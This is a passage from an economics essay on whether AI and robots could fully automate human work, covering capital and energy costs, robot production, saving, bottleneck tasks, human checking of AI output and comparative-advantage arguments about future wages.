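- $10,000 of data-centre capacity. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the cost implied by OpenAI's plans for its Stargate project, this buys 200 watts of computing.
- $5,000 of power stations and cables, to supply the 500 watts that the robot and its computing use on average.

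That comes to $45,000 per worker and $162 trillion for the world, or a little over five years of all the world's investment. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Total bill | Years of world investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $162 trillion | 5 |
| Robot costs $200,000 installed | $774 trillion | 25 |
| Robot costs $10,000 installed | $90 trillion | 3 |
| Each worker's replacement needs ten times the computing | $486 trillion | 16 |
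| One robot does the work of three people | $54 trillion | 2 |

The installed cost of each robot matters most. The $200,000 figure is the price of the robot cell in the earlier examples. Most of that money went on engineering and safety equipment, so the total bill depends heavily on whether AI can do the engineering. The estimate is too high in one respect, because it includes robots for clerical jobs that don't need them.

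The machines would be a good investment at these prices. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, or $17,000 each, so $45,000 of equipment would pay for itself in under three years, not counting upkeep. Binder estimates six weeks for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. That is correct only if someone would otherwise have paid for all 168 hours of the week. If the robot replaces one person working 40 hours a week, the payback time is 25 weeks.

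Machines also wear out, which is a harder problem. If they last eight years on average, replacing them would cost $20 trillion a year, about two-thirds of current world investment. If the world devoted a fifth of its investment to machines, or $6.2 trillion a year, the stock would grow for eight years and then level off at about $50 trillion, less than a third of what full automation requires. With investment and prices fixed at today's levels, a shortage of capital would permanently prevent full automation.

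### What factories can supply in late 2026

Present output is tiny compared with 3.6 billion machines. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated that manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year at about $100,000 each. By April 2026 a single new Chinese plant had the capacity to make that many, though not necessarily the sales, according to Reid (2026), in *China’s new factory is producing one humanoid robot every 30 minutes*. By late 2025 about 50 companies had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids, according to a count by the consultancy McKinsey reported in Fortune (2025). But McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes a wide gap between what pilots demonstrate and what is commercially viable at scale. Factories install more industrial robots, about 600,000 in 2025, but at that rate installing 3.6 billion would take 6,000 years.

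Some of the parts are hard to make in quantity. A humanoid with 30 joints needs 30 actuators, units that combine a motor with gears and bearings. The strongest small motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for some of them, and Elon Musk told investors that this was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid. If each robot contains three kilograms of magnets, 3.6 billion robots would need nearly 11 million tonnes, more than 40 years of world output at roughly 250,000 tonnes a year. Known reserves contain several times the rare earths required, but there are too few mines, refineries and magnet factories. Engineers can also design motors without rare earths, but these motors are heavier.

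In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice what they use now. It said that growth was limited by delays in grid connections and by shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. The 200 watts of computing per worker in the bill would use about 6,300 terawatt-hours a year, more than six times the 2030 projection.

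These shortages could raise the demand for human labour at first. Binder models an economy in which AGI arrives before the machines to use it exist. Investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods rise, and more people may work in factories while the boom lasts. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more years to double again. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, which would still leave most physical work to people.

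### What investors will pay for

In 2025 the five companies with the largest data-centre businesses spent roughly $380 billion on buildings and equipment. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a paper in which Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter expect this to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of American private fixed investment. Even at the 2027 rate, the $36 trillion of computing in the bill would take 33 years to buy. The Wachters calculate that the spending makes sense only if the companies expect the AI sector's productivity to rise by 170%. The companies could be wrong, or could be overbuilding to shut out rivals, so their spending is much weaker evidence of what AI will earn than of what they expect it to earn.

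Higher interest rates would normally restrain such a boom, but so far they have had little effect. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) examined loans by large American banks from early 2023 onward. Credit for investment grew about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for the same banks' other borrowers, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. Borrowers who expect large profits will pay slightly higher rates, but a rise of eight percentage points might deter them.

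In the Wachters' model, the risk-free interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, partly because the country can borrow abroad. The world as a whole can't, so for it to build more machines, somebody has to consume less or build less of something else.

Investment could also fall. Edward Conard's *Compute demand falters as token spend slows* (2026) argues that demand for computing is sensitive to price and that returns on AI investment are declining. Yglesias's *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) points out that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere, so a slump need not make the whole economy poorer for long. But a slump would delay automation. After the telecoms crash of 2001, fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and later companies used them cheaply. Data-centre buildings and grid connections would also last, but AI chips go out of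 date within a few years, so investors would have to buy much of the computing again.

### How much people save

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who published *Saving for the Machines* in November 2026, has a model in which growth depends heavily on saving. The economy grows by 11.7% a year when households choose how much to save, but by only 2.2% with the same technology when saving is held at 23%, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026).

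Saving matters less than this in an economy that needs workers. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, uses the example of hammers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so each addition to the stock of tools is worth less than the one before. Once machines need no hands, the third hammer is as useful as the first, and output is proportional to capital. Latham-Proença gives the growth rate in that case as:

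growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

Latham-Proença takes a benchmark from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which each year a dollar of machines makes 50 cents of output and 10% of machines wear out. The table shows the formula's results for those two numbers, with continuous compounding.

| Share of output invested | Growth per year | Time to double |
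|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.5% | 46 years |
| 43% | 11.5% | 6 years |
| 56% | 18% | 4 years |
| 100% | 40% | 21 months |

The first 20 percentage points of investment only replace worn-out machines, and all growth comes from the rest. Doubling investment from 23% to 46% therefore raises the rest from 3 points to 26, and growth almost ninefold. Fernández-Villaverde's model is more complex and uses its own numbers, but the table may explain why he gets such different results from the same technology.

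He expects people to save that much, mainly because automation moves income from wages to capital. The return is also attractive, since in his simulation the yield on ten-year bonds after inflation jumps from 5.1% to 13.6% when automation begins. Both numbers are high compared with the actual American yield, which was 2.77% on the day of the report.

Households with no savings get none of this return. EconoTimes puts their loss in the model at the equivalent of two-fifths to two-thirds of their consumption. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that keeping their consumption on trend for a time would cost at most a fifth of GDP. If governments took that money from saving, little might be left to invest in machines, but a tax that reduced wealthy owners' consumption would slow the build-out much less.

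Falling wages could also reduce saving, because workers save too. Edhan and Hellman use the term "breakaway" for the point at which automation no longer needs workers' savings. Suppose national income is 100 and automation needs investment of 20 a year. Workers receive 60 and save a tenth of it, or 6. Owners of machines receive 40 and save two-fifths, or 16. Together they save 22, which is enough, but the owners' savings alone are not. If automation raises the owners' income to 55, they save 22 and can fund the investment themselves. In Edhan and Hellman's model, this shift in income can bring breakaway closer even when the latest step in automation lowers output. If output fell to 95 and owners received 52 of it, they would save almost 21, still more than the 20 needed.

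The result reverses if machine owners spend their income and wage earners do the saving, as when workers save for retirement and retirees live off their capital. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes such a model, *Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which wages collapse, the young can't save, and the capital stock shrinks. Older people who already own capital gain, and later generations lose. Imas doubts that the necessary conditions would hold in practice. Rich households generally save a larger share of their income than poor ones, which favours Edhan and Hellman's version.

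### Machines that make machines

Growth of this kind depends on machines being able to make every part of more machines. In 1980, engineers in a NASA summer study designed a "seed" factory for the Moon. It would weigh about 100 tonnes, mine lunar soil, make parts from it and assemble a copy of itself in about a year. The engineers called the share of its own parts that such a system can make "closure", and they thought 90 to 96% was achievable. The rest, mainly electronics and other precision parts, would come from Earth.

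If closure is 90%, each tonne of imported parts supports ten tonnes of new machinery. At 96% it supports 25 tonnes, and at 99% it supports 100. A lunar factory at 96% closure that receives ten tonnes of parts a year can add only 250 tonnes of machinery a year, however large it becomes. It can keep doubling at a steady rate only if its deliveries double as well.

The same arithmetic applies to countries. A country that makes every part of its robots except the chips can expand only as fast as its chip imports. The world economy already makes all its own parts, so it has full closure in materials, but it depends on human labour. Binder applies the same calculation to labour. If people must do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then, but economists who stress essential human tasks dispute that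 assumption.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a whole set of factories to make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Edhan and Hellman credit Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's 2026 work with showing that enough automation of production makes machines self-replicating in this economic sense. The two conditions are different, because machines might be able to reproduce themselves while their owners spend the proceeds on something else.

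### How fast robot production could grow

In what they call a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Better individual work might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. They estimate that the number of robots could then double in about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI, compared with six years for the last doubling.

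The world would need nine or ten doublings to get from today's five million industrial robots to 3.6 billion machines. That would take 57 years if each doubling took six years, and under ten if each took one. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to get faster as robots become cheaper to make, with one to five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three, as it would if robots improved at the pace of the economy as a whole, and doublings start at one year each, the world would reach 3.6 billion machines in a little over five years. They concede that they have no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper.

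Todd assumes that costs fall 20% each time production doubles, as happened with solar panels. Ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $10,700. He thinks manufacturers could reach a billion robots a year within about five years by converting car factories and other existing plants, because the robots would need a comparable weight of material. The weight comparison seems right, since the car industry makes some 90 million vehicles a year at around 1.5 tonnes each, about twice the weight of a billion 70-kilogram robots. But the robots would also need actuators and magnets, which car factories don't make in anything like the numbers required. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years would also mean doubling output every three and a half months.

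Binder's estimate has the best data behind it. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. He estimates that with robots in place of workers, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of what the economy produces.

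Binder's yearly doubling looks far faster than the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model, but much of the gap comes from how much the economy reinvests. With Korinek and Suh's figures for machines, output doubles in 21 months if nothing is consumed. Binder's figure is a maximum for an economy that makes mostly machinery, materials and energy. If that economy reinvests only half its output, he puts the doubling time at 20 months. He also assumes AI that can do every kind of cognitive work and run any robot, so his calculation doesn't show when the process would start.

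Epoch AI's GATE model links investment in chips to the automation of tasks and then to growth, which pays for more chips. Two of the founders of Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu, worked on it. Its default settings give world growth of 23% in 2027. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the odds of growth that fast at about one in a thousand. With 2027 only weeks away, the world economy is growing at around 3%. Benzell and Fradkin accept that a model needs these links, but they object to the assumptions behind them. The modellers chose the shape of the curve that converts computing into automated tasks, and Benzell could find no basis for the starting assumption that machines already do 10% of tasks. The model also treats every pair of tasks as equally good substitutes, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

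In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that growth theory allows an explosion, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Such growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, buyers for the output, firms willing to invest, and no scarce physical inputs, all at once. Their baseline is 4 to 5% a year, and they have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could be right about the next 15 years and Binder about a later period.

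### Delay or prevention

If world investment stayed at today's level, a fifth of it could never pay for enough machines, but investment grows with the economy. The table shows how many years it takes for a fifth of world investment to cover the yearly replacement cost of the full stock of machines. The stock is complete a few years later.

| Growth of investment | Robot at $30,000 | Robot at $10,000 |
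|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 40 years | 20 years |
| 4.7% a year | 26 years | 13 years |
| 7.7% a year | 16 years | 8 years |

At 4.7% growth, close to Moll and Imas's baseline, world income doubles in 15 years. The 7.7% is Latham-Proença's figure for growth after machines take over half of the tasks that people now do. The table covers only today's amount of work, and a richer world would want more done. Still, even ordinary growth would eventually pay for enough machines, so scarce capital delays full automation by decades at most, provided the machines have passed the earlier tests.

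The delay could become a permanent limit only if the economy needed something it can't make more of. Minerals are unlikely to be that limit. Binder notes that mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years instead of every year. Land is not much of an obstacle either. Solar farms that supply 500 watts for each of 3.6 billion machines would cover roughly half the area of Germany. The cropland that feeds one person is about 40 times the area needed to power one machine.

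Davidson and Hadshar estimate that energy use has a ceiling of 1,000 to 10,000 times its present level. A machine for every worker would need only about half as much electricity as the world generates today, but an economy that doubled every year could reach the ceiling in 10 to 13 years. People might then still find work, because there would not be enough energy for machines to do everything, and people need food whether or not they work. But in an economy with a thousand times today's output, 3.6 billion people working at their present productivity would produce only about 0.1 per cent of the total, so the economy would be almost fully automated, though not strictly so.

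## How the last unautomated tasks limit the rest

A few tasks that only people can do could hold back the rest of an economy, even one with plenty of machines. Economists trace this idea of weak links to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring had stiffened in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives an example from the economist Charles Jones. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet average American income has kept growing at about 2% a year.

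### The arithmetic of weak links

The standard way to describe such an economy is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (α₁y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output compared with today's. Each y is the amount of one task that the economy does, also compared with today, so every y starts at 1. Each α is that task's share of today's costs, and the shares add up to 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

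Y = 1 ÷ (α₁/y₁ + α₂/y₂ + …)

Suppose machines make some tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks account for a share s of costs. Their terms in the production function's sum fall to zero, while the other terms still add up to 1 − s. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1/2, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). For any σ below one, the multiple is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
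|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer. If the tasks that account for half of all costs became free and unlimited, output would double. At 90% of costs it would rise tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold, but it would be unlimited only if machines did everything.

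These multiples don't account for displaced workers moving to other tasks, so they are too low to the extent that people can change jobs. Suppose 100 people divide their time equally between two equally costly tasks, and machines make one of them free. At an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles if the 50 displaced people stop working. If they move to the other task instead, twice as much of it gets done and output quadruples.

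The choice of σ matters even more. Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for how easily machinery replaces labour, and treat these as upper limits for σ. They also note that computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly. If computing could easily have replaced other things, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about machines that do a limited set of tasks, but a machine that could also do the scarce tasks would make them less scarce, whatever the value of σ.

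### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation has contributed to productivity growth, the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. This required knowing when machines took over each task. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, such as fitting a car's windscreen, and estimated what fraction of each task machines did in different years.

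By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. In 2023 people did the remaining 19% of the tasks and received 58% of the income, as one would expect if their tasks were the scarce ones.

A firm gains little at first from switching a task to a machine, because it switches when the machine and the worker cost about the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. At that rate, a machine that costs the same as a worker today will cost about half as much as the worker in 20 years, other things equal.

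They then imagined that automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the third of tasks they already did, but as those tasks became cheap, further improvements would have mattered less and less. In this scenario, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023.

The 87% depends on ChatGPT's dates, and in the January draft Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. ChatGPT's list also includes only tasks that the industry needed in both 1950 and the present, so it leaves out tasks that disappeared when a product was redesigned, such as placing Tesla's fibreglass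 mats. The 87% also assumes that σ is 0.3. If σ is 0.1, the loss is 57%.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the simulation once with automation continuing as it has across American business, and once with every industry automating as fast as computer manufacturing has. These are the results in their March 2026 draft:

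| | Business as a whole | Computer manufacturing everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated yearly, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person in 2020, when the simulation starts | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Unlimited income, if machines can do every task | not within a century | just before 2060 |

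The model that produces "unlimited" income leaves out land and energy, and real growth would run into limits on both before income became unlimited. The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual American trend.

Growth and wages in the very long run depend on whether machines can do the last tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers. This would rule out near-full automation as well as strict full automation. If machines can do everything, growth accelerates without limit and the labour share falls to zero. But in the slower simulation, the two outcomes would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, Balsinde (2026) puts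 unlimited income about two centuries away if machines can do every task.

In May, Jones presented new runs in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He calls the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Growth in 2040 in that case is now 13% instead of 9.6%. The slower case has changed less, with income in 2060 now 15% above its old trend, compared with 19% in the January draft and 13% in March.

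### Whether the pace is too slow

Both simulations base their initial pace of automation on history. To see how much that pace matters, suppose machines take over a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year. The table shows how long it would take for people's share of all tasks to fall from 19% to 1%.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Years |
|---|---|
| 1.7% | 172 |
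| 4% | 72 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 30% | 8 |

In the simulations the pace picks up, so the wait is shorter than in the first two rows. Jones and Tonetti give a rough test for whether growth will eventually explode, in the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Here x is the share of remaining human tasks automated each year at the start:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ yearly growth of total output

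Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With people improving at 0.5% a year and total output growing at 3%, Φ is about 0.98 in the slower simulation, just below that threshold, and about 2 in the faster one. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the slower simulation, with the same pace of automation, would lift Φ to 1.3.

Responding to the January draft, the economist Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model contains nothing specific to AI. Its numbers come from the past several decades, so they can't reflect what AI has learned to do in the last few years. New ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out AI that improves AI, and digital workers that a firm can add by buying more computing power.

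The tasks that remain unautomated become more valuable to automate as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose tasks that make up 90% of costs become ten times as plentiful while the other 10% stay as they are. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5, total output rises about fivefold, and the scarce tasks' share of spending rises from 10% to 53%. Spending on them, and so the market for any machine that can do them, rises 28-fold. A larger market doesn't guarantee that someone will invent such a machine, but it increases the incentive to try, which Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out.

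The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than double the rate in Jones's fastest case. Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow growth mostly to the low elasticity (0.2, according to the post), but argues that it stops mattering once human labour is no longer the scarce input. The remaining disagreement is about when robots will do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030 and thinks ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building.

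The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they can't settle this. Tests of robots are more relevant, and they show rapid improvement from a low level. The best language model controlling a simulated humanoid still failed in 39 of 100 episodes this autumn. To reach human reliability at unfamiliar physical work in about four years, machines' failure rates would have to keep falling quickly even once they were low. Even then, growth of 30% would require enough of these machines to exist.

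Jones's faster case includes part of the critics' view, since it more than doubles the initial pace of automation, but it omits their main claim that one general system could take over many of the last tasks at about the same time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

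### Why wages can rise and then fall

The people who hold the last tasks do well as long as they hold them. In the earlier example of 100 people with two equally costly tasks, each person might earn $100 a day. When machines make the first task free and everyone moves to the second, output quadruples. If the machines cost nothing, each person now earns $400. If someone then builds a machine that does a day of the second task for $80, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work. Wages fall below the original $100, even though the country is richer than ever.

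*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two essential parts. People and machines can replace each other within a part, but more of one part can't make up for a lack of the other. If machines can do only the first part, each additional machine makes human work scarcer relative to everything else. Wages rise and the labour share approaches 100%, until the shortage of people stops growth. If machines can do both parts, the labour share eventually falls towards zero and growth continues even without more workers.

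Rising wages are poor evidence that automation will stop short of the last task, since in the model wages rise until machines can do that task. Jones applies the same reasoning to radiologists and Uber drivers. Radiologists have kept their jobs and now earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Uber drivers have one main task, and he expects their wages to fall if cars drive themselves.

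New tasks don't necessarily help workers either. Economists who expect them to usually assume that people will do each new task first and machines will learn it later. Growiec points out that this assumption fails if machines can do new tasks from the start.

His examples are less convincing than his model. He contrasts Kodak, which employed about 145,000 people at its peak, with Instagram, which 15 people founded, and treats Instagram as a fully automated service. But Instagram relies on phones and networks that other companies' workers make and maintain. He also says Amazon puts a book in a customer's hand without any human input, although more than a million people work there. Both companies show that work can move to other firms or other tasks when an industry changes.

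### When automation stops short

Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from history. *Data-Driven Automation*, by the economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, derives it from data instead. In their model, doing a task produces records that make machines better at it, so workers gradually train their own replacements. With no sharing of data between tasks, the economy approaches full automation if:

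σ ≤ 1/η

where η measures how strongly additional data raises a machine's productivity. If quadrupling the data doubles productivity, for example, η is 0.5 and the threshold for σ is 2.

Suppose machines have plenty of data on translating documents and very little on repairing roofs. If people can't substitute more translations for a sound roof, they keep paying for repairs. Each repair adds data, and machines eventually learn the work. If people can easily substitute translations, investment goes into translation, which produces still more translation data. The automation of roof repair falls further behind, and human workers may go on repairing roofs indefinitely.

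In this model, the weak links that keep people employed for decades in Jones and Tonetti's simulations also ensure that machines eventually learn every task. Wages rise at first and then stagnate. They grow without limit only if automation remains partial.

If data on one task also helps machines do others, and these links connect every task directly or indirectly, the economy approaches full automation whatever the values of σ and η. For example, a robot that learns to handle tiles in a bathroom might need fewer examples to handle them on a roof. If the links are weak, people can still do much of the economy's work for a long time while a few data-rich industries automate quickly.

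Even where automation is eventually complete, people's share of tasks shrinks slowly, following a power law. The table compares one such path with one where the share halves every ten years.

| Years from now | Power law | Halving every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 70 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 150 | 6.3% | 0.003% |

Under this power law, each halving takes twice as long as the one before. Machines can do the remaining tasks, but so inefficiently that people cost less. This slow decline assumes a fixed stock of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest in more machines, growth explodes in finite time, but wages still stagnate. The model also assumes that data never goes out of date, which is optimistic for a factory that changes its products every year.

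### Whether people will always have to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the last human task will be checking what machines have done. Computing keeps making work cheaper to produce, but people have time to verify only so much of it. They point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result in seconds. Epoch's pilot experiment supports their argument, since only someone who understood the research could see that GPT-6 Astra's finished-looking report was wrong.

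If a report takes an hour to write and 12 minutes to check, and a person has to check every one, each person can produce at most five times as many reports as before, however fast the AI is. But firms rarely need to check everything. As with tests of robots, a random sample of about 3,000 reports without an error is enough to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. Checking the sample takes 600 hours whether the AI writes 10,000 reports or ten million, while checking all ten million would take two million hours.

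Sampling also has limits. An error rate of one in 1,000 means 10,000 bad reports in ten million, which may be acceptable for restaurant reviews but not for prescriptions. Showing that fewer than one in a million is wrong takes about three million checks, or 600,000 hours, which is a year's work for 300 people. The firm also has to repeat the checks whenever the program or the work changes substantially. Human checking could therefore last longest where mistakes are dangerous and the work keeps changing.

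Machines can do some of the checking. A scale can verify the weight of a parcel, and a proof checker can verify a formal mathematical proof. Catalini and colleagues distrust AI that checks other AI, because both may have the same blind spots. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors. This is a good reason to use different kinds of checks, but human checkers share blind spots too, and their attention wanders. People remain necessary only where they catch errors that no affordable combination of machines would.

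Firms also do not have to wait for human approval. Waymo's cars make nearly all their decisions without it, and the company judges their safety from records of many miles of driving. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect firms to profit from releasing unchecked work when others bear much of the cost of mistakes. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating their jobs leaves fewer experts later. Meanwhile, today's experts are recording what they know in a form that can train machines.

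These concessions weaken the claim that checking sets a lasting limit on automation. If firms skip the checks, output can keep growing while undetected errors accumulate. Insurers or regulators could stop this by making firms pay for their machines' mistakes, but firms would then choose whichever method of checking caught the most errors for the money, and that might be another machine. A law could require a human signature on each decision, but then people would keep the work because voters wanted them to have it, even if machines did it better.

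## Whether people would be hired if machines could do everything

Even if machines learned the remaining tasks, including checking one another's work, owners would still have to decide where to use them. As long as machines are scarce, this can leave jobs for people who are worse than a machine at everything.

In a hypothetical town, one AI system runs ten hours a day. In an hour it can check 20 sets of accounts or teach ten lessons, while a person can check one set or teach four lessons. The residents need 40 lessons a day and want as many accounts checked as possible.

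| | Lessons | Sets of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 120 |
| AI, with a person checking accounts for ten hours | 40 | 130 |
| AI, with a person teaching for ten hours | 40 | 200 |

The AI gives up two sets of accounts for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only a quarter of a set. She therefore has a comparative advantage in teaching, even though the AI teaches more than twice as fast.

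Her pay depends on what compute is worth. Her day of teaching frees the AI for four hours, so the town would pay her up to $400 a day if an extra hour of compute costs $100, but only up to $4 if it costs $1, even though her comparative advantage is the same in both cases.

### A limit that applies only to machines

The economist Noah Smith gives the best-known version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. In his example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The compute is worth more in engineering, so its owner uses it there and the human sees the patient. Smith thinks that if AI raised average income to $10 million, rich people would happily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

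Smith's argument holds only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, a condition he says many readers missed. Compute could be such a limit because human brains don't use chips, but energy could not because people need it too. Smith therefore wants laws that keep data centres from taking too much energy and land. These laws might not be necessary if chips are the tighter limit, and he notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

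Smith also argues that no amount of AI would make comparative advantage irrelevant, since a richer society has more uses for AI, which keeps raising their value. This is the weakest part of his case, because the $2,000 is only what one more unit of compute adds to engineering today. As owners add compute, they run out of the best projects and start on worse ones. If a unit of compute eventually produced only $500 an hour in engineering and in medicine, a human doctor who does a fifth as much could charge at most $100 an hour. New uses for AI could slow this decline, but greater wealth doesn't guarantee that each unit of compute is worth more. The price of computing has fallen for decades even as people have spent more on it.

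### The comparison with horses

Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. According to Smith, the main problem was that horses needed stables on city land and people to look after them, and owners found more profitable uses for both. Feed mattered less because it was getting cheaper. If a horse's work is worth $3 a day and its keep costs $4, the owner gets rid of it.

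Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not a particular number of jobs or a wage that anyone can live on. The teacher in the town gains from a job at $4 a day if she has no other income, but she can't live on it.

Competition for land could make people's work worth less than the food they need, as happened with horses. The cropland that feeds one person could hold enough solar panels to power about 40 machines. Suppose land is the only scarce resource and each machine does one person's work. Competition would then push a day's pay down to the day's rent on the land that powers one machine, which would buy about a fortieth of a day's food. Barnett warns of this kind of outcome, in which wages fall below subsistence. It is a distant prospect, since solar panels need little land and can go in deserts.

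Unlike horses, people can also own land and machines, and they can vote. Smith expects governments to tax or restrict AI long before anyone starves because of it. These measures would protect people's incomes but not necessarily their jobs.

### How pay becomes tied to compute

In October 2025 Restrepo worked out what a competitive market would do if AGI existed and compute kept growing. In his model, people and machines can both do any task:

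work done on a task = hours of human labour + compute used on the task ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute needed to do the work of one hour of human labour. It differs by task, and AGI means that it is finite for every task. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy and machinery required.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, like the weak links in the previous section. Output can't keep growing unless the economy does more and more of this work or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy and delivering goods. The economy can grow without doing more supplementary work, such as the arts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

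Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose machines grow all the food but only people deliver it. As compute increases, food piles up and the price of delivery keeps rising. Since α is finite, that price eventually exceeds the value of the compute needed to make the deliveries, so owners move some compute into delivery. People may still make deliveries, but the growth comes from machines.

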